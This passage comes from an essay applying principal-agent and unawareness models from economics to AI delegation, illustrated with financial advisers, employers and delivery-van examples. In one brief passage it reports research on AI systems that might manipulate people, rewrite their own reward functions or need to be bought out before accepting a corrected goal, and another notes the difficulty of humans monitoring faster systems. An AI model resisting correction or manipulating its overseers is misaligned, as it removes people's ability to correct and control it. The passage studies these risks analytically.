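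The scarcity of such models is evidence neither for nor against Hanson's view, because none of the reasons for it has to do with whether a smarter agent is dangerous. Economists did not study weaker principals, find that the losses were small, and then drop the subject.

### Financial advisers and other experts

Weaker principals are easier to find if the principal is whoever delegates the task, even when somebody else writes the contract. Someone who asks a financial adviser where to put her savings is delegating, and the adviser usually understands the products and the sales incentives much better than she does. Kőszegi describes several models of this relationship, including one by Inderst and Ottaviani (2012). In their model, when clients are naive, companies that make expensive products pay advisers commissions to recommend them, and the advisers do so even when another product would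 be better for the client.

For example, an adviser is helping a client choose between two funds, A and B, which each cost 10. Fund A is right for 70% of clients and fund B for the other 30%. The right fund is worth 100 to the client and the wrong one is worth nothing. The adviser can tell which is right. Bad advice lowers his payoff by 15, through complaints, fines and a bad conscience.

Without an adviser, the client buys A and gains 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 on average. With an adviser who earns no commission, she always gets the right fund and gains 90. Now the company behind B raises its price to 40 and pays the adviser 20 for each sale. Even when A is right for the client, recommending B brings him 20 − 15 = 5, so he recommends B to everyone. A client who trusts him expects to gain 100 − 40 = 60, but on average she gets 0.3 × 100 − 40 = −10, which is worse than not investing.

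A client who knew just as little about the funds, but who understood how the commission would affect the adviser, would realise that he recommends B to everybody. She would ignore him, buy A and gain 60. The first client loses the remaining 70 because she fails to reason about the adviser's motives, not because she lacks information about the funds.

Like the principal in the standard model, the naive client can decline to hire, but she hires anyway because she misjudges what she will get. This is the kind of concrete model Hanson asked for, one in which the agent's better understanding makes delegation worse than having no agent. The models Kőszegi describes predate Hanson's essay by several years, but the client does not appear in the consumer finance literature as a principal who hires an agent.

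The harm in the example is far from catastrophic, partly because the adviser can only recommend A or B. The client can lose at most the 40 paid for something worthless, whereas the earlier principal overlooked an action that did 10,000 of damage. The adviser's own cost of 15 also limits the harm, because a commission below that amount would not change his advice. A regulator can use this, as the table shows.

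| Arrangement | Client's average gain |
|---|---|
| No adviser, client buys A | 60 |
| Adviser earns no commission | 90 |
| Adviser earns 20 for selling B | −10 |
| Regulator caps the commission at 10, B still costs 40 | 81 |
| Both funds must pay a commission of 20, A now costs 30 | 67 |

Kőszegi reports that Inderst and Ottaviani, along with Murooka (2013), found that capping commissions, banning them or making them uniform across products can all raise clients' welfare. These remedies rely on a regulator to understand the adviser's incentives on behalf of a client who does not.

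Competition gives customers limited protection. Murooka found that even perfect competition among advisers does not bring commissions down to a competitive level. The maker of a bad product has to pay advisers enough to stop them from telling clients that something better exists, and the clients ultimately bear that cost. Rival companies often have little reason to explain hidden charges either, since a customer who understands them may stop being profitable. Where companies do compete hard, they lower the prices that customers notice, which partly offsets the hidden charges, but Kőszegi considers this protection very partial.

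Models of credence goods add few examples of a weaker principal, because the customer in them usually knows less than the seller but reasons just as well. Credence goods are services, such as car repairs and many medical treatments, for which the seller knows what the buyer needs and the buyer may never find out whether she got it. Suppose a minor repair costs a garage 50 and a major one costs it 200. If the garage charges 100 and 250, it makes 50 either way and has no reason to invent a major fault. If it charges 100 and 300, it makes 50 more on a major repair, which gives it a reason to invent a major fault. A customer who knows the garage's costs can work this out from the price list and go elsewhere, and in the usual models she does. The exceptions are models in which the economist also makes the customer naive.

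Carlier and Davidson's claim is too broad if it covers everyone who relies on a cleverer expert, but it holds up better for principals who set the terms themselves. The saver in these models does not design the adviser's pay. Economists ask how companies will treat her and how a regulator might help, but not what contract she should offer. AI developers, by contrast, choose the goal and the training of the system to which they delegate. Economists have rarely modelled a principal who has a naive client's difficulties and must also write the contract.

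### Agency theory applied to AI

Most researchers who apply agency theory to AI use the standard theory, in which the principal lacks information but reasons perfectly well, so their work leaves this gap unfilled.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield made the best-known early attempt in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), published a year before Carlier and Davidson's post. They likened an AI system's reward function to an incomplete contract, one that doesn't cover every situation. They listed several reasons why contracts are incomplete and matched each with a reason why developers get rewards wrong. One is bounded rationality, since neither a lawyer nor a developer can think of every contingency. They therefore recognised the weakness that matters for accidents, but they did not model a developer who has it.

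The results that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrowed from economics mostly concern a principal who knows what she is doing. In one, an agent has less reason to investigate a problem if a well-informed principal may overrule it, so she can do better by staying uninformed. She understands the whole situation and chooses to stay uninformed, which is very different from overlooking an action. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also considered AI systems that might manipulate people or rewrite their own reward functions. They called the lessons for these systems more speculative because nobody knew how, or whether, such systems would develop. They suggested that people might have to "buy out" a powerful system by offering it something in return for accepting a corrected goal.

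Legal scholars have gone further in describing the problem. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies the economics and law of agency to AI systems that plan and carry out tasks for a user. Much of the analysis concerns information, since a user may not know beforehand what a system can do, or afterwards whether it did the job properly. Kolt treats a difference in skill as a separate problem, which makes monitoring hard even when the principal can see everything the agent does. A company with no engineers of its own, for example, cannot easily judge whether an engineer it hires has met safety standards.

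Kolt expects AI to make this worse, because AI systems may work at superhuman speed and scale and take actions that people find unpredictable or unintuitive. He quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning about machines whose action is so fast and irrevocable that people lack the information to step in before it is complete. He also cites the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, who find it circular to ask humans to monitor systems that are meant to outperform them. Other AI systems could do the monitoring, but Kolt notes that they could fail in the same ways.

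This describes a weaker principal in words but not in a formal model, so Kolt cannot say how the losses would change as the difference in ability grew. Kolt also thinks that many failures of present AI agents have the opposite cause, the agent's lack of competence. For example, better incentives would not help a customer-service system that misstates company policy in an unfamiliar case. An AI system can be far faster than its principal and still understand the task less well.

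*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, by Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, stays closer to the standard principal-agent model. It gives three reasons why a principal cannot fully observe a language model. Each model receives text that the principal may never see, nobody can readily interpret its internal calculations, and it may not reveal the reasoning behind its answer. A human principal also has limited time, and delegating is pointless if checking the work takes longer than doing it.

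These obstacles make it hard for the principal to see what the agent did. In the paper's worked example, a mine owner solves the usual hidden-action problem with a bonus for finding gold, which raises her expected profit from 1,000 to about 1,433. She has no trouble with the calculation and knows that the miner can only work or shirk. The paper also considers teams made up entirely of language models, where a supervising model is the principal. It too lacks information, because it cannot take in everything its subordinates have read and written.

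Other recent work follows the same approach. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026), the principal is a user who pays for AI output, and the agent is a provider that might secretly substitute a cheaper model. The user knows the typical quality of each model's output and can pay for an inspection. If she can afford one and it reveals which model the provider used, the hidden-action problem disappears. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) mentions several related contract models that deal with a provider's hidden choice of model, an AI system's effort, or an auditor who is expensive to use. As that paper describes them, these contract models concern what the principal can observe or what it costs her to check, rather than how well she reasons.

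One new model includes a difference in understanding, but as usual the principal is the one who understands more. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) is meant as a contribution to contracts for human-AI cooperation. Its agent has a mistaken picture of how actions lead to results, while the principal knows the truth. She infers the agent's beliefs from its behaviour, then calculates the lowest payments that will get it to do what she wants. That would suit a developer who understands the world better than her system does. A model of an accident would have to reverse the roles, so that the system knows what its actions will do and the developer has to write its goal without knowing.

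*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) lists the features missing from existing models among the field's open problems. AI agents may have vast and changing sets of actions, the usual assumptions about rationality may not hold, and the agents' computing abilities may change what a contract can achieve. According to the survey, research on these questions is only beginning.

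## Unawareness: not having thought of a possibility

An employer pays a worker a bonus if his sales record shows he hit his target. She has considered that he might slack off and that customers might be scarce, but it has never occurred to her that he could falsify the record.

Schipper's (2014) survey, *Awareness*, describes unawareness as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. An employer who is unaware of a possibility hasn't thought to ask about it. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, borrow an example from the contract theorist Oliver Hart, who planned a house without foreseeing that city regulations might rule out the driveway he wanted. They also distinguish unawareness from failing to understand something. A doctor in the 1940s did not foresee a disease like AIDS, but if asked what AIDS was, she would have known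 that she didn't know.

### Zero probability, risk and ambiguity

Suppose a falsified record would cost the employer 500, and an audit would prevent the loss. If she knows that 2% of workers falsify their records, she faces risk, and the audit is worth 10 to her. If she thinks falsification could happen but can't say whether the chance is 1% or 10%, she faces ambiguity, also called Knightian uncertainty, and the audit is worth between 5 and 50. If she has considered falsification and ruled it out, she gives it probability zero, and the audit is worth nothing to her. An unaware employer doesn't buy the audit either, but only because she has never thought of falsification.

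The last two employers would respond differently to a bet. The one who has ruled out falsification would bet any sum that the record is honest, whereas the unaware one has no opinion to bet on. *Preference-Based Unawareness* (Schipper, 2011) uses this difference to define unawareness. An event is "null" for someone if changing what she would receive in that event never changes her choices. Falsification is null for both employers, but honesty is null only for the unaware one. The test is awkward to run because offering the unaware employer the bet makes her aware of falsification.

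The difference between being unaware of a possibility and giving it a probability of zero may not matter if the parties sign a contract once and never discuss it. Both employers offer the same bonus, skip the audit and lose 500 if the worker cheats, so an ordinary model with a probability of zero would predict the loss just as well. The difference matters when something could bring the possibility to mind. A worker who plans to cheat an unaware employer has a reason to avoid the word "audit", and contract models in which the agent chooses what to reveal depend on this incentive.

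### Why an ordinary model cannot express it

Economists usually model knowledge with a state space, written Ω, which lists every way the world might be. Each state specifies the answer to every question in the model. An event is a set of states, such as all those in which the worker falsifies the record. In each state, a person regards certain states as possible, and she knows that an event has occurred if it occurs in all of those states.

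The employer's case involves two questions, whether the worker hits his target and whether he falsifies the record, so Ω has four states. If she regards all four as possible, she doesn't know whether he falsifies the record. Because this is true in all four states, she also knows that she doesn't know, so the model describes an employer who is wondering about falsification. If the economist gives the two falsification states probability zero, she is instead sure that the worker is honest. If the economist deletes those states, the worker can't falsify the record at all.

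In the standard version, anyone who doesn't know something knows that she doesn't know it. Some economists tried to model unawareness by relaxing this. Dekel and colleagues illustrate the attempt with Sherlock Holmes's friend Watson, who draws no conclusion from a dog that didn't bark, and the same pattern fits the employer. Suppose there are three states:

- In state *a* the worker falsifies the record, a customer complains, and she learns what happened.
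- In state *b* he makes an honest mistake, the stock count comes out wrong, and she learns that too.
- In state *c* the record is correct and nothing happens. She draws no conclusion from the silence and still regards all three states as possible.

In *c* she doesn't know that he falsified the record, and she doesn't know that she doesn't know it, because she still regards *a* as possible, and in *a* she would know. This looks like unawareness. *c* is the only state in which she is unaware of falsification, so "she is unaware of falsification" is the same event as *c*. But she always knows that she doesn't know *c* has occurred, so by the same test she is aware of *c*. The model therefore implies that she is aware of being unaware of falsification in particular, which makes no sense.

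### The 1998 theorem

Dekel and colleagues proved that no repair of this kind can work. They write *K*(*E*) for the set of states in which a person knows event *E*, and *U*(*E*) for the set in which she is unaware of it. ¬ means "not", ∩ means "and", ⊆ means that one event implies another, and ∅ is the event that never happens. They allow any definition of *U* that meets the first three conditions below. The fourth is a condition on knowledge.

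| Condition | In symbols | For the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | *U*(*E*) ⊆ ¬*K*(*E*) ∩ ¬*K*¬*K*(*E*) | If she is unaware of falsification, she doesn't know that it happened, and doesn't know that she doesn't know |
| KU introspection | *KU*(*E*) = ∅ | She never knows that she is unaware of falsification in particular |
| AU introspection | *U*(*E*) ⊆ *UU*(*E*) | If she is unaware of falsification, she is also unaware of being unaware of it |
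| Necessitation | *K*(Ω) = Ω | She always knows whatever is true in every state |

Together these imply that *U*(*E*) = ∅ for every event, so nobody is ever unaware of anything. The proof takes one line:

*U*(*E*) ⊆ *UU*(*E*) ⊆ ¬*K*¬*KU*(*E*) = ¬*K*(Ω) = ∅

Suppose the employer is unaware of falsification. By AU introspection, she is unaware of being unaware of it. By plausibility, she then doesn't know that she doesn't know that she is unaware. But by KU introspection, "she doesn't know that she is unaware" is true in every state, so this event is the whole of Ω. She therefore doesn't know Ω, which contradicts necessitation, under which she always knows Ω.

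Rathke's *On the state-space model of unawareness* (2023) makes the obvious reply that an unaware person shouldn't know everything that is true in every state. It argues that unawareness itself violates necessitation and proposes a revised condition that still allows real unawareness. Dekel and colleagues had partly anticipated this reply. They replaced necessitation with a weaker demand, that someone who is aware of an event should know obvious truths about it, such as "if he falsified the record, he falsified the record". Even then, anyone who is unaware of one thing is unaware of everything and knows nothing. Dropping necessitation is therefore not enough, and Rathke's defence depends on the particular condition that replaces it. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) also disputes how widely the theorem applies. It distinguishes three notions of awareness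 and argues that standard state spaces may be inadequate for only one of them.

Dekel and colleagues traced the difficulty to two assumptions behind any standard state space: every statement is either true or false in every state, and whether a person knows a statement depends only on the states in which it is true. "He hit his target or he didn't" and "he falsified the record or he didn't" are both true in every state. An employer who knows the first must therefore know the second, even if the idea of falsifying the record has never occurred to her. The same states describe both what could happen and what she thinks could happen, but an unaware person's description should be less complete than the economist's.

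### Limiting her sentences or her states

The computer scientists Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern had dropped the second assumption in 1988. As Schipper's survey explains, they attach to each state a list of the sentences a person can think of. The employer's list contains sentences about the target but none that mention falsification. She *implicitly* knows whatever is true in all the states she considers possible, and *explicitly* knows only the truths that are also on her list.

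This approach is flexible enough to represent someone who reads only the first few search results, because the list can depend on the order of the sentences. But implicit knowledge is hard to interpret when the person lacks the idea altogether. Schipper compares it to Isaac Newton saying that he knows the theory of relativity but is unfortunately not aware of it. Kubono and Tojo (2025), in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability*, point out a related flaw, that reasoning within implicit knowledge can yield conclusions that nobody should count as explicit. Suppose the employer implicitly knows that the worker falsified the record, and that if he did, he missed his target. It follows that he missed his target. Because that sentence is on her list, she explicitly knows it, even though the only argument for it depends on a thought she can't have.

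*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) drops the first assumption instead. It uses several state spaces, ordered by how much each can describe. The employer's case needs two spaces. The upper space has the four states from before, and the lower space has only "he hits his target" and "he misses it". Each upper state maps to the lower state that leaves out falsification, so "he misses it and falsifies the record" becomes "he misses it".

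In all four upper states, the employer regards only the two lower states as possible. Falsification is neither true nor false in those two states, so she is unaware of it. The last step of the 1998 theorem's proof now fails because "She doesn't know that she is unaware of falsification" mentions falsification, and is therefore true in the upper states but has no truth value in the lower ones. She can fail to know it while knowing every obvious truth she can express.

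The two spaces also describe what each party thinks about the other. The worker considers upper states possible, and in all of them the employer's thoughts are confined to the lower space, so he knows that she is unaware. From the lower space, the worker's thoughts appear to be confined there too, so the employer takes it for granted that he sees the job as she does.

Heifetz and colleagues used their model to show that unawareness can reverse a standard result in economics. In their example, a firm's shares are worth 100. The owner knows that a lawsuit might lower their value, and the buyer knows that an innovation might raise it, but neither has thought of the other's possibility. Both are glad to trade at 100. Ordinarily, a rational buyer would ask why the owner wants to sell, and economists have proved that this rules out purely speculative trade. This buyer can't work out the owner's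 reason because she has never thought of a lawsuit. An employer who hasn't thought of falsification similarly can't see why a worker is so pleased with his contract.

Heifetz and colleagues assume that whatever a person knows is true. This assumption does not suit fraud, because an employer who trusts a falsified record becomes certain of something false. Schipper's survey describes later versions of the model that relax this assumption.

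### How beliefs change after a discovery

Suppose the employer now reads about a worker elsewhere who falsified his record. She can't use Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising probabilities, to work out what to believe. The rule removes possibilities that the evidence has excluded and scales up the probabilities of the rest, but it can't add a possibility or raise a probability from zero. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose a rule for revising probabilities when a new possibility is added.

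The model distinguishes three kinds of discovery: new outcomes, new actions, and new links between actions and outcomes that a person already knew about. Yellow fever in Panama is an example of a new link. French doctors there stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the mosquitoes that carried the disease bred in the water. The doctors knew about both the bowls and the fever but did not imagine that the bowls could contribute to the fever. The model includes a missing link of this kind in the state space but gives it probability zero.

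Karni and Vierø assume that a discovery doesn't change how a person would choose if only the old possibilities were at stake, so those possibilities keep their relative likelihoods. Before her discovery, the employer gave a real success a probability of 0.8 and an honest failure 0.2. If she now gives a faked success a probability of 0.1, she scales both old figures down by a tenth, to 0.72 and 0.18, and a real success is still four times as likely as an honest failure. If she later found proof that the worker hadn't faked anything, Bayes' rule would take her back to 0.8 and 0.2, which is why Karni and Vierø call their rule reverse Bayesianism.

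The rule does not supply the 0.1. Suppose the employer is using the no-fines contract from the earlier example, so that before the discovery she expected to gain 60. With a 5% chance of a faked success costing her 500, she expects to gain 0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 500 = 32. With a 20% chance, she expects to lose 52. She should go on delegating only if the chance is below about 11%. Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their theory doesn't predict the probability of a new event, but answer that Bayesian theory doesn't supply anyone's starting probabilities either. That is a fair defence of the rule as a standard of consistency, but the employer still needs an estimate of the chance of a faked success.

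*Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) shows that if the results of different actions are statistically independent, the probabilities of the newly discovered results are enough to determine all the others. The employer still needs a way to obtain those probabilities. The paper also mentions an experiment whose results were consistent with reverse Bayesianism, and a criticism that the rule makes no definite prediction about which available action a person will choose after discovering a new outcome.

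Keeping the old ratio of success to failure makes sense only if the discovery leaves the employer's earlier evidence intact. If she took the figure of 0.8 from past sales records, the discovery gives her reason to doubt those records. Suppose she decides that one in eight of the recorded successes was fake. Her new figures should be 0.7 for a real success, 0.1 for a faked one and 0.2 for an honest failure, so real success is now 3.5 times as likely as honest failure, not four times.

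### Knowing that something is missing

In the 2013 model, the employer believes that her list of possibilities is complete, both before and after every discovery. But someone who has been surprised before may suspect that her list is incomplete. Knowing that one has probably missed something, without knowing what, is called awareness of unawareness.

This is compatible with the conditions of the 1998 theorem, which rule out only knowing that one is unaware of a *specific* event. The employer can know that there is some event she is unaware of, without being able to name it. To express this difference, a logic needs a way to say "there is something". Halpern and Leandro Rêgo developed such a logic in work published in 2006 and 2009. *A Logic for Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* (2014) presents a simpler alternative. It can express less but still covers all of their motivating examples,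 and a mechanical procedure can always determine whether a formula holds.

Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, add probabilities by putting one more outcome on the list, "none of the above". When a discovery names part of that outcome, the old describable outcomes keep their relative likelihoods, as before. The probability left on "none of the above" may shrink, as when finding a new region of the Earth leaves fewer to find, or grow, as when discovering the structure of DNA raised questions nobody had known to ask. The table shows both cases for an employer who starts with a 5% suspicion and then learns about falsification.

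| Outcome | Before the discovery | After, if less seems left to discover | After, if more does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real success | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Honest failure | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Faked success | not on the list | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| None of the above | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

Suspecting that there are possibilities she hasn't thought of can change what a person does before she discovers any of them. Karni and Vierø give the example of a traveller in Spain who must choose between the known route to India round the Cape of Good Hope and an untried route to the west. If she fears the unknown, and only the western route could end in something unheard of, she has a reason to take the known one. Similarly, an employer might prefer a familiar worker to a new kind of worker.

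Karni and Vierø also assign a value to the unknown outcome, which can reflect fear or excitement. The employer with a 5% suspicion expects 0.95 × 60 = 57 from the outcomes she can describe, so she should hire unless she values the unknown outcome below −1,140. Karni and Vierø infer both the probability and the value from a person's choices. Those choices can be consistent even when both figures are badly wrong, so a principal who wants to guard against what she has missed needs protection that doesn't depend on getting them right.

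## Models in which the agent knows of options the principal has not thought of

In the usual contract models with unawareness, only the agent has overlooked something, and the principal must decide whether to tell him. In the example of the task worth 100, an agent who works hard out of habit and has never thought of shirking accepts a flat wage of 10, and the principal keeps 70. If her contract mentions effort, he realises that he could shirk, so she has to pay 25 for success and keeps only 60. *Incentives for Unaware Agents* (von Thadden and Zhao, 2012) showed that she does better to say nothing unless his habits fall well short of what she wants. *Asymmetric Awareness and Moral Hazard* (Auster, 2012) considered an agent who has overlooked an event instead of an action, such as a manager who has never thought that a product might turn out to be dangerous. If the firm's owner keeps quiet,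 he can pay the manager the minimum when the firm has to recall the product, and the manager asks for nothing in return for that risk. If the owner mentions recalls, he can use them as evidence of how hard the manager worked. He therefore mentions events that are unlikely but depend heavily on the manager's effort. Auster also describes a model by Filiz-Ozbay (2012), in which an insurer decides which risks to mention to a customer. In all three models the aware party writes the contract, so they cannot show what happens to a principal who has overlooked something herself.

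### A harmful action that the principal discovers too late

Zhao (2008), in *Moral Hazard With Unawareness*, allows either party to be unaware of its own possible actions or of the other's. The principal begins with a possibly mistaken view of what the agent has thought of. She then sets his pay and decides whether to use the contract to tell him about something he may have missed. After they sign, either party's action may surprise the other.

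This model fits an employer who has never thought that a worker could falsify his sales record. She offers the usual bonus, he falsifies the record, and she loses 500.

This harm follows almost immediately from the assumptions. The economist gives the worker a harmful action that pays him better than working and assumes the employer doesn't consider it, so the worker will take it. The economist also chooses the size of the loss, which could just as well be 5 or 5 million instead of 500.

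In everyday cases, the loss is usually small. The doctoral thesis *Unawareness and Contracts* (Zhao 2010) mentions a car dealer who quietly changes features not listed in the contract, such as the air conditioning, and an insurer who delays a payment. Buyers of a cheap printer may also not have thought about the price of its cartridges. Such customers lose part of what the purchase was worth. The loss is limited by what a car dealer or an insurer can do, so a model of a different agent would need a different limit.

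Zhao also found that awareness is not always valuable. For example, when the worker with good habits discovers that he can shirk, this lowers the principal's payoff by 10. Similarly, if the employer learns about falsified records and adds a clause forbidding them, the clause may deter a worker who had already thought of falsifying records, but it also gives the idea to one who had not.

### Hiding the middle of the range

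In Auster and Pavoni's model, the principal controls the agent only by listing the actions he may take, and she can list only actions she has heard of. The agent first decides which further actions to tell her about, and then she writes the list. He learns the facts that determine which action is best only after she has written the list, and then he chooses from it.

Suppose the shop from the earlier example needs a delivery van. The size it needs is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The manager always wants a van 0.3 larger than the shop needs, and vans are on sale in every size he might want. Head office's loss is again the square of the difference between the size the shop gets and the size it needs. If head office knew about every van, it would let him buy any van up to size 0.7.

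Now suppose head office has heard of only a few small vans. The manager does best to tell it about every van except those between roughly 0.45 and 0.95. Head office then has to decide whether to permit the 0.95 van. It can work out that he would buy that van whenever the shop needs more than 0.4, because the size he wants is then closer to 0.95 than to 0.45. In those cases the shop needs 0.7 on average, which is halfway between the two vans, so head office does equally well with either and would prefer the larger one if it were very slightly smaller. It therefore permits the 0.95 van, which it would have refused if it had known about the 0.7 van.

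Doing this means the manager has to settle for a van of 0.45 when the shop needs 0.3 and he would like 0.6. But he gets a much larger van whenever the shop's needs are high. If his loss is the square of the difference in size between the van he gets and the one he wants, it falls on average from 0.072 to 0.025, while head office's rises from 0.054 to 0.078.

Auster and Pavoni's proof shows why the manager gains from hiding something in such a wide range of cases. If he hides only a narrow band of vans around 0.7, he loses some vans just below 0.7, but the next one down is nearly as good for him. The limit also goes up a little, which benefits him whenever the old limit was holding him back. He has no reason to hide the small vans, because head office would permit those anyway.

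A more biased manager hides more, as the table shows.

| | Bias 0.1 | Bias 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest van permitted if head office knows them all | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Vans the manager hides | 0.82 to 0.98 | 0.45 to 0.95 |
| Head office's loss if it knows every van | 0.0087 | 0.054 |
| Head office's loss if he hides some | 0.0095 | 0.078 |

Hiding options doesn't help the agent if head office already knows of the van at head office's ideal size limit, which is 0.7 in the main example. Head office will then permit nothing larger, whatever the agent reveals, so he may as well reveal everything.

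Under ordinary uncertainty, where head office can imagine a van of every size but does not know which ones are on sale, it would permit every size up to some limit, whatever the manager told it. He might still manage to raise the limit, but he could not create a gap below it. Auster and Pavoni mention one case in which he can create the gap even though head office is aware of every size. If head office can get a van only through the manager, he can decline to make the middle sizes available.

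Head office's losses stay moderate because it understands every van on its list. It knows how each would suit the shop and can predict which one the manager will buy, so it correctly expects a loss of 0.078. It could also ignore everything the manager revealed and choose among the vans it already knew, so his selective disclosure cannot leave it worse off than if he had told it nothing. The employer in Zhao's model has no such protection, because the worker can take an action that she never approved.

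### Listing what is permitted or what is forbidden

A principal who knows every action can list either the ones she permits or the ones she forbids, with the same result. Auster and Pavoni point out that the two lists are no longer equivalent when she has overlooked some actions. If she lists only forbidden actions, the agent may do anything she has not thought of, and he has no reason to tell her about those actions, since she might forbid them.

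In the van example, a list of forbidden vans could include only the few small ones head office had heard of. The manager would buy exactly what he wanted, and head office would lose 0.09 instead of 0.078. The difference is small because the only options head office doesn't know about are vans of other sizes. Suppose the manager could also buy a worthless van from a company he secretly owns, and would prefer to. Head office would then lose 5 with a list of forbidden vans, but still only 0.078 with a list of permitted ones, because the worthless van would not be on it. The moderate losses in Auster and Pavoni's model therefore depend heavily on the principal listing what is permitted rather than what is forbidden.

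They also depend on Auster and Pavoni's assumption that the principal fully understands any option the agent reveals. If the manager told head office about a van of exactly the right size but not about its dangerous brakes, head office could permit the van and still suffer a loss it had not foreseen.

*Delegation and Information Disclosure with Unforeseen Contingencies* (Lei and Zhao, 2021) comes closer to this problem. The principal is an investor who knows about every project but not about everything that might happen. The agent is a financial expert who knows all the possibilities and whose preferences differ from hers. He decides which possibilities to mention, and she then decides which projects he may choose from. He picks one after seeing what happens.

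An investor who has never thought of a collapse in property prices may not bother to forbid a fund that makes sense only if prices collapse, because she expects that the expert would never choose it. Lei and Zhao found that less aware investors tend to permit more projects, which gives the expert more reason to keep them unaware. He tells an investor everything if she already knows about a wide range of possibilities, but otherwise he reveals only some of them or none. An investor who already knows enough does not forbid more projects when she learns more, but only shifts her restrictions in a way that suits the expert, so he has no reason to keep anything from her.

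Less aware investors permit more projects in this model because it assumes that an investor permits any project she expects the expert never to choose. Lei and Zhao also analyzed the case where she permits only the projects she expects him to use. An expert whose preferences are fairly close to hers then reveals every possibility, because she does not permit a project she sees no use for. As with the vans, much depends on what the agent may do when the principal has not considered an option.

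### Reopening the contract

A list of permitted actions also rules out good options that the principal has not heard of. Auster and Pavoni therefore considered a contract that the parties can reopen. Once the agent has learned the facts, he may propose one action that is not on the list, and the principal can accept it or hold him to the original terms.

Suppose head office has permitted every van up to size 0.45 and also the van of size 0.95. The manager learns that the shop needs a van of 0.3, and he proposes one of 0.6, which head office had not heard of before. Head office infers that he prefers it to the vans at 0.45 and 0.95, so the shop must need something between about 0.23 and 0.47. If head office refuses and the shop's need is near the top of that range, he will buy the van at 0.95, which is far too large. Head office accepts because its expected loss is 0.068 if it does and 0.094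 if it refuses.

In this case the head office is wrong to accept the van at 0.6. Its loss is 0.09, but if it had refused, the manager would have bought the van at 0.45 and the loss would have been only 0.0225. A head office that knew of every van would have noticed that the manager always proposes exactly the van he wants, worked out that the shop needed 0.3, and refused. The unaware head office cannot work this out because it has not thought of the other vans he might have proposed if the shop had needed something else.

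Even so, head office gains on average. When the shop needs a van of 0.45, the manager now proposes one of 0.75 instead of buying the one at 0.95, and head office's loss falls from 0.25 to 0.09. Its average loss over all the sizes the shop might need falls from 0.078 to 0.067. The manager gains too, because he can now get exactly the van he wants in the middle of the range. Auster and Pavoni's result is surprising because it relies on the principal drawing weaker conclusions than a fully aware principal would. If she could interpret each proposal perfectly, she would reject some, and the agent could no longer safely propose what he wants.

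This calculation assumes that head office knew about the vans at 0.45 and 0.95 from the start, so the manager could not have hidden a wider range. If it knew less, the chance to reopen the contract would lead him to hide as wide a range as he could initially, because that raises the largest permitted size and he can propose the missing vans later. In a worked example with the same kind of preferences, Auster and Pavoni found that the principal benefits from renegotiation only if she already knows of an action whose distance from her ideal limit is at most about 1.21 times the agent's bias. For this manager, that distance is 0.36. If the nearest vans head office knew about were at 0.3 and 1.1, each 0.4 from its ideal limit, its loss would be 0.081 with a contract that the parties can reopen and 0.078 with the fixed list.

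### A survey of Italian investors

Some evidence suggests that advisers do hide the middle of the range. In *Limited Awareness and Financial Intermediation*, Auster and Pavoni (2022) applied their model to banks and other advisers who invest for customers. They collected reports from about 1,400 Italian investors on their dealings with advisers between 2007 and 2017. They tested each investor's financial knowledge with 17 questions and compared the result with what the investor remembered being offered.

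Less knowledgeable investors reported fewer products and perceived the range as more extreme. They also bought products that were riskier, more exotic and harder to turn back into cash. The pattern remained when Auster and Pavoni controlled for differences in wealth, income, education, willingness to take risks and signs of naivety.

These findings fit the model, but they do not show that advisers concealed anything. Investors reported what they were offered and how extreme the offers seemed. Someone who knows little about finance may forget an unremarkable bond fund or regard an ordinary product as exotic. The purchases of risky products could also result from the commissions that companies pay advisers. The shortage of moderate products is better evidence for this model because commissions would not obviously cause it, but this finding also depends most on investors' perceptions.

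The assumption that many investors have never heard of common products is better supported. Auster and Pavoni cite surveys of Italian households from 1995 and 1998, in which almost everybody had heard of current accounts, but only 65% of potential investors had heard of stocks and about half had heard of mutual funds.

Competition helps these investors in the model. Each investor meets one or two advisers, and if she meets two, she chooses the one who shows her more products. An adviser does not know whether he has a rival, so he risks losing the investor if he hides products. The more likely a rival is, the more products advisers reveal. If advisers can make money from fully informed investors, strong enough competition leads them all to reveal everything. With moderate competition, some advisers reveal everything while others hide a great deal.

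When advisers cannot tell which customers are well informed, those customers can help or harm the rest. If advisers profit from informed customers, they reveal more options to attract them, and everyone else sees more options too. If advisers lose money on informed customers but cannot turn them away, they make up the loss by hiding more options from the others.

Auster and Pavoni draw the policy lesson that a regulator need not teach investors about every product, because telling them about one well-chosen product can remove the adviser's reason for hiding several more. For the same reason, telling head office about the van at 0.7 would lead the manager to reveal all the others. But the regulator has to know which product to mention.

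### Costs and flaws that only the agent knows about

An agent can also profit when the principal knows everything he might do but has not thought of some fact about the job. Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, study a buyer who has not thought of some of the costs a contractor might have. Their model is the latest version of the one Auster and Pavoni named as an exception to the usual pattern. The contractor knows all the possible costs, including his own, and may tell the buyer about some that she has missed. She then revises her beliefs and offers him a choice of contracts, and he picks one or turns the job down.

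A simplified example with a single price shows why whether the agent tells the principal about costs she has missed depends on which costs they are. A homeowner wants a new kitchen that is worth 100 to her. She thinks a builder's costs are equally likely to be 50 or 60. She offers 60, which a builder with either cost will accept, and expects to gain 40.

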